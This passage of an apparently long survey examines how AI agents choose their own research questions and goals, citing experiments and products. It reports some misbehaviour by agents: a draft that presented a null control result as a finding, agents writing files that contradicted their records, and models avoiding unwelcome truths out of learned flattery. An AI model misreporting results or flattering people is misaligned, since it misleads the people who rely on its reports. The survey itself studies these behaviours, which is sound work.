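| 11 | No field, with a hint about societal problems | gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 1 | 14 | PFAS chemicals in drinking water |
| 12 | As in run 11, starting from new technologies | gpt-6.1-sol | 2 | 0 | 15 | Disease monitoring in wastewater |
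| 13 | As in run 12 | Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Translating Japan's weather warnings |

The biggest change came between runs 10 and 11, when Fujimura removed computer science as the field and added a sentence inviting research on themes such as using open data to discover societal problems, or proposing tools to help solve them. In run 11, 14 of the 15 candidates were about societal subjects such as water, energy and health. None of them matched a candidate from the two previous runs, although the model and its software were the same.

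A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Runs 9 and 10 had almost the same area setting, and the agent produced seven pairs of matching candidates across them, even though neither run had access to the other. So the model tended to repeat itself when given similar instructions.

It is less certain that the added sentence caused the change, because the same revision also told the agent who its readers were and forbade it to take topics from the limits on its own computing resources. Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the hint. Fujimura describes the 13 runs as observations rather than controlled comparisons, because the model, its software and other parts of the instructions often changed too. Even so, this small revision shifted nearly every candidate, so the person who wrote it had some part in the agent's choice of question.

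The ban on drawing topics from resource limits was a response to run 10, in which 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had imposed limits of this kind on the run, and the agent seems to have treated its own working conditions as research topics, though nobody had meant them as suggestions.

The table also contains some evidence that the choice of model affects the topics proposed. Runs 7 and 8 had the same area setting but different models. Claude Opus 5.5 devoted 15 of its 18 candidates to AI and research practice, while gpt-6.1-sol devoted 4 of 15 and wrote mostly about computer systems and mathematics. Other parts of the instructions also changed between those two runs, so this comparison is confounded, like the others. Runs 11, 12 and 13 all had instructions in Japanese. Opus built 14 of its 15 candidates around Japanese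 institutions and data in run 13, while gpt-6.1-sol used neither in runs 11 and 12.

### Five runs without a filter

Fujimura then translated the instructions into English, fixed them and ran the system five times with gpt-6.1-sol. The instructions set out a long procedure for finding a question. The agent first listed the three ideas it could produce most easily and marked them as obvious. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, described what each lets people do, and looked outside computer science for someone who could now make a judgement that had not been possible before.

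Each candidate faced six checks:

- Does the study really need the new technology?
- Has anyone already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
- Does the answer follow from the definitions or from how people collected the data?
- Can the agent check any AI judgements against public facts?
- Can the agent use the technology, or its published results, in this run?
- Would each possible answer change somebody's decision?

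The agent scored the candidates and sent its top five, without the scores, to another model for criticism. It chose by adding up the scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Feasibility did not count toward the total, but the agent had to narrow any question with a feasibility score of 2 or less.

All 77 candidates from the five runs were about society or the environment. The agent took between 33 and 72 minutes to settle on a topic each time, and it finished every study. The runs produced these papers:

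| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do corrections to satellite data improve the detection of one-year changes in tree cover? | Not consistently |
| How much do published forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several will pass a temperature threshold together? | Not much, without further figures about the places jointly |
| Does returning to the same locations improve estimates of change in Swiss crop diversity? | Yes, but predicting no change was more accurate still |
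| Do yearly summaries of satellite data recover more small wetlands than seasonal images do? | Yes in the planned test, with one way of choosing training points, but not reliably across mapping projects |
| Does satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns? | The study did not establish that it does |

These questions are sensible but fairly similar. Four of the five use the same kind of product, a set of numbers that summarises a year of satellite images for each spot on the ground. The agent listed one such product, AlphaEarth, in all five runs, although no run could see the others. Fujimura partly attributes this to the procedure, because few recent technologies have both free outputs and public facts to check them against.

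The model that criticised the candidate questions raised between 21 and 26 points per run. These never changed which question the agent chose, but they did improve the comparisons. In the Swiss study, for instance, the agent switched to farmers' own declarations after the critic pointed out that its planned reference map would have introduced the same errors into calibration and testing. Claude Opus 5.5 later re-ran each study from its records and reproduced the numbers. It objected mainly to how the drafts interpreted the results. In the last study, the agent had scrambled the satellite data as a control and found an effect as large as with the real data, but its draft still presented the effect as a finding. The agent corrected this after the review.

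Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They mostly placed the papers at or near workshop level, with low marks for novelty. Of the 20 reviews, 19 described the answer as partly predictable from the design. Nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions. Fujimura concludes that the system is still weakest at choosing a question that matters and whose answer the design doesn't settle in advance.

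The claim to have reported everything holds up with one flaw, which the paper discloses. Fujimura had planned to exclude a pilot run and count five later ones, but after seeing three results decided to count the pilot and skip the last run. Claude Opus 5.5, which managed the runs, also wrote the paper's first draft.

### Novelty on paper and in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of experts in a study involving more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Judges rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three authors, researchers carried out the ideas and the model's advantage disappeared, according to Fujimura's summary. A proposal may look original because it overlooks a difficulty that would have deterred an expert,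 and that difficulty only appears once someone does the work.

How original a model's ideas look also depends on the procedure used to generate them. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of generating ideas on 40 scientific topics, using two models. Three other models scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Method | Originality, GPT-5.4 | Feasibility, GPT-5.4 | Originality, GLM-5.2 | Feasibility, GLM-5.2 |
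|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Agent from the study by Si and colleagues | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| The AI Scientist, template version | 4.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| The AI Scientist, template-free version | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| CAR, the researchers' own method | 6.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's template version produced the least original ideas and the most feasible ones. This fits its prompt, which calls for ideas the model can carry out with the code provided. The choice of method changed GPT-5.4's originality score by up to 2.5 points, while switching to the other model under the same method changed the score by at most 1 point. In this test, the instructions and software around a model therefore affected originality more than the choice of model did, but two models are too few to show whether this holds generally. The scores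 are also only a rough guide, because Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.37 between their judges and human experts on originality.

### Adding one researcher's taste

If models lack taste, people could try to supply it. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a system that designs and tests ways to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of pillars. An earlier version had drifted into making small refinements to whatever was scoring best.

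The new version had two safeguards. First, before each experiment, the system filled in a card with a prediction and the result that would count against it, and it could not change them afterwards. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points but counted as a failure because its card required 3. Second, the researchers used interviews to build kkanbu, a store of one person's research preferences. At four points in each experiment, including the choice of what to try next, the agents consulted kkanbu and received an answer in that person's voice.

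The researchers ran the whole system once with kkanbu and once without it. The score is the robot's success rate in percent, averaged over six pillar densities, with more weight on the crowded rooms.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Predictions that failed, of those completed | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted the robot after training | 5 | 0 |

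The system without kkanbu didn't drift either, and it trained the best robot. After analyzing two failures, it looked at the example runs the robot was learning from and found that the expert in them never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames. The system made new examples with sidestepping and braking, and the robot's score rose. But it had reached the same diagnosis in seven separate lines of research before acting on it in one of them. With kkanbu, the system carried lessons from one line of research to another.

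Kkanbu mainly changed which directions the system explored. Only the version with kkanbu tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training. One of those attempts, a filter that slows the robot when it is about to hit something, raised a trained robot's score from 87.5 to 92.4. The second figure is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of five settings using the same tests. The researcher's profile already listed adapting a robot after training as one of four directions, so the agents were following a direction a person had given them.

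Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out two serious weaknesses in the comparison. A different researcher operated each version, so kkanbu's influence can't be separated from the operator's. Both versions also used cards and a scoring rule that reflected the first researcher's taste, so the experiment can't show what the agents would have done with no human taste to guide them.

### When people fix the question

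Another way to test agents is to give them a question that researchers already consider worthwhile. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two good papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

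Kirgis and colleagues designed this test because narrow tasks leave out open-ended research and peer review is overstretched and inconsistent. People chose the question, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents can choose a good one. It does test the many smaller choices that follow, such as which explanation to pursue and when to abandon an approach. The sample is small, at two papers, and newer models may already do better.

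Agents have a much better record when they can pick their own problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave large groups of coding agents a scope, either a narrow topic or a whole field, and a standing objective to "make real, correct, useful progress, and do not stop". The researchers supplied papers and computing tools but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

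Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer has verified some of the proofs. They released the agents' output unedited, without selecting the best of it. Some of the work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months, so not all of it depended on the newest models.

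The swarms may have done better than Kirgis and colleagues' agents partly because a computer can check a proof but not the answer to an open-ended question about AI. Another likely reason is that an agent with a broad scope can drop a problem it can't solve and move on to one it can, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents couldn't do. Fujimura makes a related point about the five unfiltered runs, where the agent could finish every study partly because it had chosen questions it could finish. A system that picks its own questions will tend to look more capable than one that has to answer somebody else's. The test of its judgement is whether anyone else wanted the answers, which isn't yet known for most of the swarms' output.

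### A disputed discovery

Outsiders often can't tell how much of a research choice was the AI's. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations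 and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article that first appeared in The New York Times.

If that is right, it answers the suspicion that the Copenhagen team's work leaked to the agents, but not Mestre's other point. A biologist who knew the field could have directed the agents to a promising family of enzymes without seeing the Copenhagen results, and the agents would still have done all the searching. Two groups of experts might well choose the same family independently.

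The full prompts would largely settle how much people guided the search, especially with a log of everything people told the agents while it was running. Fujimura published such records for all five runs. It would also help to know how many other searches Anthropic's agents had made, and who decided this one was worth announcing.

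## What language-model agents do when they are given no task

Voyager, The AI Scientist and the agent swarms all had a standing objective, however broad. Some researchers have removed the objective to see what a model does without one. A language model needs some text to continue, so they write a prompt saying that there is no task. The agent can still get ideas about what to do from that prompt and from anything else the researchers give it.

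### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each. The agents could save and search notes and write to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply, but they could not run code. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next.

Szeider told language-model agents, "You have no external task and can do what you want," and found three patterns of behaviour. Some agents set up a project and worked through it, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature.

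| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one project, o3 studied algorithms that imitate ant colonies and came up with "negative pheromones", which would mark routes to avoid. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a Python program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced its steps in text and found four bugs.

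One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, and concluded that it could not predict its actions in detail. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It then asked the same question about itself, and later what kind of consciousness it might have.

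No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of the session. The agents could have asked the operator for more capabilities, so the absence of such requests is informative. The other absences are less informative because the agents could act only on their notes and messages.

### What the prompt and the operator suggested

The prompt gave the agents more direction than the quoted sentence suggests. It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to "proactively choose what to explore". One o3 agent then adopted the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which partly copies the prompt. With that wording, it isn't surprising that every agent found something to investigate.

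Most of the rest of the prompt described the agent's own situation, including its cycles, its record of past thoughts and its lasting memories. The agent had little else to read, so its own existence was the most obvious subject. Fujimura's research agent had similarly turned the limits on its computing resources into research topics. But the prompt can't fully explain the choice of subject, because GPT-5 and o3 read the same text and wrote about other things.

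The operator's replies also suggested topics. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved the agent's definition and supplied examples. In the Opus run, the operator questioned a loose comparison with Gödel's theorems, and the agent then turned to scientific theories of consciousness. A later remark that the operator was mortal led to the agent's closing theme, that limited time gives things meaning.

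The three models that wrote to the operator most often were also the three that studied themselves in every run. The conversations may have led them to study themselves, or models inclined to discuss themselves may also be inclined to start conversations. Repeating the runs without an operator would help distinguish between these explanations.

Szeider describes some models as behaving deterministically because all three runs of each followed the same pattern. But Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, where a model tends to respond to the same prompt in similar ways, so three matching runs are weak evidence of a stable inclination. The differences between models given the same prompt are better evidence that behavior depends on the model. Szeider used only one prompt, so it is unknown whether any of these patterns would appear with a different one.

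In a further test, each model continued the finished conversations of all six models and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). GPT-5's average rating was at most 3.7, whichever model's conversations it continued. Grok 4 gave itself 1.0 when continuing its own conversations and 9.3 when continuing those of Claude Sonnet. For at least some models, what they write about their own nature depends heavily on the text they are continuing. Szeider does not claim that any of the models is conscious and thinks that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the patterns.

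The small Qwen agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied also made projects, though more modest ones. Besides its calculators and prime number checkers, it wrote a leap year checker, a temperature converter and a palindrome checker. The agent decided what to save between runs, and when it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again, which explains some of its repetition. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save each task with what it had done and the outcome. A user could also steer it towards newer ideas, but only briefly, because it didn't save the advice.

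### Reading the files and stopping there

Both experiments gave the agents little to work on. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave their agents folders of office work from four fictional public services: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a council's monitoring of its waterways. Each folder contained unfinished work that the team had the authority to complete, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the records.

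Each agent had up to 50 turns, in which it could read and write files, run restricted Python code and declare itself finished. Three of the four prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Ten models each made 15 attempts with each prompt in each of four folders, for a total of 2,400 runs.

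In the open-ended runs, 96.9% of the agents read the records, but only 18.7% wrote a file or set themselves a task. In 80.3% of the runs, which Kozachek and Srivastava call idle, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. A run can count towards both the 18.7% and the 80.3% if the agent set itself a task but wrote no file. The agents in idle runs were still active in a sense. Across the whole study, agents used 27% of their turns to reread files.

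Asking the agents for a summary had the opposite effect. They produced something in 86.0% of runs, but only half of the agents read the records they were supposed to summarise.

The models differed greatly in how often they produced something under the open-ended prompts. The table shows each model's rate in the office folders and in an earlier experiment with an almost empty folder.

| Model | Office folders | Almost empty folder |
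|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0% |

A high share doesn't mean useful work. In 52% of its open-ended runs, Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with accurate and specific files in 37.2% of runs, but in another 13.3% it wrote something that contradicted the records. (Those two figures come from checking the files themselves, which catches some that the table's measure misses.)

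### Why the files never change

In a real office, a colleague's reply or an approaching deadline can prompt an agent to act, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent took the initiative or just reacted. Kozachek and Srivastava's folders changed only when the agent changed them, so an agent that wrote a report on turn 30 couldn't be responding to something that arrived on turn 29. That left the model, the prompt and the folder's original contents as possible causes, and the researchers could vary each of them.

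Agents produced something in 18.7% of runs with the office files and 16.0% without them, a gap small enough to be chance. The models kept much the same ranking, although some changed a lot, in opposite directions. The files had a clearer effect on attempts to test the limits of the environment, which fell from 0.87 turns per run without them to 0.34 with them. Most of these attempts were just reasoning about blocked software.

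The method still can't separate a model's own preferences from the folder's suggestions. An agent that settles a pending review has chosen to act, but it learned from a file that the review was pending. Some agents also look less active in a static folder than they would at work, where events would prompt them.

The agents also could not ask anyone questions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. That would be a reasonable reply to a colleague who had said only "you have no assigned task", but the study had to count it as inaction.

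Kozachek and Srivastava tested the effect of wording by giving two of the models four rephrased prompts. Rephrasing changed how often these two models produced something but had little effect on the kind of thing they produced. Llama, for example, wrote only boilerplate in every version, but the share of its runs that produced anything ranged from 30% to 100%.

They also tried a more businesslike prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as before, working on the unfinished business in only 3.1% of runs. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4, did so in 87% of runs, but in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records.

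That exception matters because the choice of models is the study's main weakness. Kozachek and Srivastava had a small budget. Four of their ten original models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and none of the ten was among the leading models when the paper appeared in November 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was also active under an open prompt. When told to do what it wanted with the city budget, it wrote a file with specific content in 13 of 15 runs, although it got something wrong in 6 of those. It ran through different software from the others, which may have affected its results. Still, the 80% figure describes the ten original models and shouldn't be taken as a forecast for the strongest models.

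### Carrying on without a task

Agents behave differently when the next step is obvious than when they are given an office folder, which suggests many possible jobs but no particular first step. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded agent sessions partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see what the agent had done so far, its current surroundings and the available actions. The instructions also allowed it to ask what the task was.

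GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five models, often acted instead of asking. It took an action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% on a simulated shopping site, but only 36.7% in a simulated science lab. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the scene suggested a concrete next step, such as when it was holding an object beside a shelf. It acted 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

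The original operating instructions stayed in place, so the models had some reason to keep going. But an agent that seems to be pursuing a goal may only be continuing a familiar sequence, and training could encourage this. When the researchers trained seven models to imitate recorded sessions, the models' attention generally shifted over time from the words of the task toward the current scene.

### Making models do the work they choose

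A model can say it likes a task without having to do it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. (The Voyager paper's lead author is a different Wang.) Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices rather than their statements a revealed preference.

One experiment offered a choice between a short version of a task and one twice as long. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors and making up funny meanings for acronyms.

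People who dislike a task tend to want less of it, but a model might prefer short answers in general. To allow for that, Wang and colleagues estimated how the probability of choosing the short version depends on length:

P(short) = σ(a + b log₂ T)

Here T is the typical length of the model's answer to the short version, a and b are numbers fitted to its choices, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They averaged this probability over the range of lengths the model had produced, separately for tedious and creative tasks, and subtracted:

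Δ = average P(short) for tedious tasks − average P(short) for creative tasks

A positive Δ means that the model avoids length more when the work is tedious. Most models had a positive Δ, and it tended to be larger in more capable ones. The correlation between Δ and a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't reason first, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

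### Questions made from the models' own writing

Another experiment used questions from the website Quora. The researchers picked 180 real ones in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and explaining a concept. They then added 20 "leisure" questions, made in three steps:

1. Models wrote about anything they wanted.
2. Llama 3.3 70B read each piece and wrote a question, in the style of Quora, that might have prompted it. A piece about mushrooms and their relatives became a question about what makes fungi so special.
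3. The researchers used 20 of these questions as a tenth category.

Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked categories was typically more than 600 Elo points. By the formula used for Co-Scientist's hypotheses, a 600-point gap means the model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

The result is some evidence of a tendency that persists across prompts, since the subjects that models write about freely are also the ones they choose when offered an alternative. But the leisure questions may also appeal to models for other reasons. The fungi question could easily pass as a request to explain a concept, which was the models' next favourite category. Such questions are also impersonal and unlikely to need an awkward answer, and the same study found that models strongly avoid questions where an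 honest reply would be unwelcome.

Good writing probably doesn't explain the preference for leisure questions on its own. Models prefer well-written questions, but Llama made many of the leisure questions casual or oddly capitalised. A good control would be to turn essays on assigned subjects into questions by the same method. If models liked those just as much, the preference would have little to do with what they write when left alone.

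### Free time

For the open-ended part of the study, Wang and colleagues first asked each model for 20 pieces of writing on any subject. Of the 400 pieces, Llama 3.3 labelled 336 as contemplative. Memory and attention were the most common themes, but others such as silence, stillness and imperfection were also popular.

Each model then got 20 sessions with a computer terminal and web access. The prompt began "You have some free time" and told the models to do whatever they liked. Their choices now varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set or patterns from Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid live or die. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often got confused by the tools and gave up early.

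More capable models used more tools, stayed active for longer and covered more topics within a session. This is another reason not to assume that the results of Kozachek and Srivastava's idle runs apply to the leading models, especially since their ten models included versions of the same two weak ones.

The shift from meditations to mathematical pictures also shows how much the setting matters. The terminal may explain part of the shift, since it makes it easier to draw a fractal but not to write an essay about silence. The phrase "free time" might also prompt the models to choose hobbies that people with terminals write about online. Each session lasted at most ten turns, so nobody knows what the models would have done next.

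### Coherence

A model chooses inconsistently if it picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. Wang and colleagues counted how often a model's choices formed such a cycle. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Their preferences were also stronger. The measure of strength, S, is the average distance between the estimated probability of each choice and an even chance:

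S = average of |p − 0.5|

S is 0 for a model with no preferences and 0.5 for one that always makes the same choice between the same options.

Some of the inconsistency comes from models favouring a task because of its position. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had odds of 257 to 1 of choosing whichever occupational task came first. When the researchers left out the models with strong position biases, the trend towards fewer cycles in more capable models weakened a little for the Quora questions. For the occupational tasks, which came from a test of professional work, it shrank to a correlation of −0.25, which could well be due to chance. So the evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences is fairly good for questions but poor for longer pieces of work.

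### Can training explain the preferences?

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want models that will do tedious work, so they have no reason to train an aversion to it. They train models to help people, yet the models would rather answer abstract questions that came out of their own writing. Real estate was one of the least popular sectors in the occupational test, and there is no obvious reason to train a model to avoid its tasks.

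This is good evidence that the developers didn't intend the preferences, but weaker evidence that training didn't cause them, because training often has unintended effects.

The comparison with creative tasks rules out a general dislike of length as the explanation for the aversion to tedium, but it doesn't rule out a dislike of likely mistakes. All three tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, while none of the creative ones does. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, its chance of producing a perfect list is about 45% for 80 temperatures (0.99⁸⁰) and about 20% for 160. If training had rewarded only flawless answers, a model might well have learned to prefer shorter lists of this kind, with no similar pressure to write fewer metaphors.

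This explanation has a problem too, because stronger models make fewer mistakes but showed more aversion to tedium. However, they may also have had more training with automatic checks. Researchers could test it with a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying a list of words.

Another possible source is the human text that models learn from before they are trained to be helpful. People complain about sorting lists and enjoy writing about memory, and a model could pick up both attitudes without being rewarded for either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their results with those of base models, which have gone through only this first stage. Such a comparison is possible for at least some of the 20 models. Meta, for instance, has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. However, a base model would need worked examples to follow the format,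 and those could influence its choices.

The aversion to real estate might come from the particular tasks. The test had 20 tasks per sector, and some depended on reference files that the model would see only after choosing. The researchers warn that features correlated with a label, rather than the label itself, could be driving the choices. They also found that models avoid unwelcome truths, and suggest this may be because people rewarded earlier models for flattery, and later training removed the open praise but left a reluctance to disappoint.

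The preferences are therefore real as patterns of choice, and several are probably unintended, but their origin is still unknown. The most direct way to find it would be to offer the same choices to saved copies of one model from different stages of its training.

### Weeks off in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project by AI Digest, offers a more realistic setting for this question. Several agents, built on models from different companies, have their own computers and a shared chat. The organisers usually set a goal for the week, but they have sometimes told the agents to choose their own. The messages that opened three of those weeks appear in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026).

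| Week | What the organisers asked for or ruled out | A project that appears in an agent's own messages |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No documents or spreadsheets, and no tracking of supposed bugs | A piece of computer-generated art, "Flowing Noise Waves" |
| December 2025 | Something entirely new, with clearing the email inbox as an extra | An "Atlas of Friction", a record of supposed system failures |
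| February 2026 | Something new, without sleeping, waiting or monitoring | An "AI Village Time Capsule", an archive of the agents' work |

Each page also has an account of the week written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI Digest warns that these accounts may contain mistakes, so they are a poor basis for counting what each agent did. The organisers' messages and the agents' quoted words are more reliable.

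The organisers' restrictions may be the most informative part, because they wrote them after watching the agents for months. In October they observed that the agents had been making a lot of documents and spreadsheets, and that some kept reporting their own errors in using a computer as bugs. The December message didn't repeat the ban on bug reports, and an agent compiled its atlas of failures. After an organiser explained that most of the failures were the agents' own mistakes, the agent wrote that it "must pivot immediately".

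If an agent repeats a habit two months later without being asked, that is better evidence of a lasting tendency than any single choice of project. But the agents keep memories from week to week, so the habit could come from their notes rather than from the models. Running the same models with their memories cleared would show which is the source.

The February message gave a broader hint by telling the agents that one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about to retire after 293 days in the village, longer than any other agent. One agent then proposed an archive of how they had all worked together, and another wrote a long series of essays, including one on how the village forgets what it learns. As in Szeider's runs, agents with a free choice wrote about their own situation just after someone had described it to them.

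### Products that look for work

Some commercial agents now search for things to do between requests. In a simple version, the software checks every few minutes whether the user is away and, if so, sends the model a fixed prompt to look for something useful to do. The model might read its notes on earlier work, score a few possible tasks for usefulness or novelty, and start on the best one. The user didn't request that task, but the model chose it using a prompt and a scoring rule that someone wrote.

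OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes agents that have their own cloud computers, connect to thousands of apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background". To do this, it reads the user's connected apps with tools that can't change anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot found that an early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved.

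A dot has far more to guide it than the agents in the no-task experiments. Its standing objective is to help a particular person, whose messages and files contain plenty of unfinished business. Choosing to prepare a forgotten invoice takes some judgement about what matters, but most people in the same position would have chosen something similar. Because OpenAI picked the example, it doesn't show how often the unrequested work is useful.

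On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A dot can now sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords, and Plus users in the United States can have ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) identifies five design choices for agents that act without a request. One is how far an agent goes before it checks with the user. It can prepare something and keep it in reserve, suggest it, or carry it out. What triggers the agent is a separate choice, and can be a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review of what might need doing.

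Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software in simulations lasting seven to ten days. Even the strongest agents had trouble postponing work that competed with what the user was doing. In a separate study, 30 participants often turned down help that interfered with their current work, but accepted it if the agent did the job while they were away, even when the result needed correcting. Their trust fell sharply after an agent misjudged just once how much they wanted it to do, even when the work was correct. Doing the right amount afterward didn't always restore their trust.

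## Whether a self-proposed goal is instructed or intrinsic

When one of OpenAI's dots prepares an invoice that its user had forgotten, nobody has asked for it. But OpenAI built a product that looks for ways to help, and the user connected it to their apps. The goal could be OpenAI's, the user's or the model's, depending on which decision one considers. For six systems, the table shows who made each of the five decisions behind a self-set goal. The autotelic learner is CURIOUS, the simulated robot arm that practises whatever it is getting better at. The "do what you want" agent is the one Szeider ran with no task.

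| System | Standing objective | Area | Particular task | Success check | When to stop, what to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | People | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with rules from people | People |
| CURIOUS | People, as a formula for learning progress | People, as four kinds of goal | The agent, partly at random | People, as a reward function | People |
| Absolute Zero | People, as a reward | People, as three types of Python task | The model | Python, running the program in the task | People |
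| The AI Scientist | People | People | The model, though people picked three of 161 ideas | The model's own measures, then human reviewers | People |
| Fujimura's agent | A person | A person | The agent | The agent's planned tests, then another model | A person |
| "Do what you want" agent | People: continuous exploration | The agent | The agent | Only the agent's own judgement | People |

People set the standing objective in all six systems, and an AI named the particular task in all six, so one column alone could support calling the goals either instructed or intrinsic. The systems differ most in how success is checked. Engineers wrote the formula used to check whether CURIOUS has put the cube in the right place, while Szeider's agents relied only on their own judgment of whether an essay on consciousness was finished.

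Even Szeider's agents had a standing objective, and their prompt included an instruction to act on their own initiative: "All activity must originate from you."

### Four positions

Nachkov and colleagues regard such goals as delegated, because somebody built every agent and wrote its prompt. The agents they hope to build have a bounded implementation but behaviour that looks unbounded, "so it appears they are choosing their own goals". Their software fits this view. When a task was due, the software inserted a short reminder to generate one, and the agent complied. An agent that writes a task because of such a reminder is following an instruction, however original the task.

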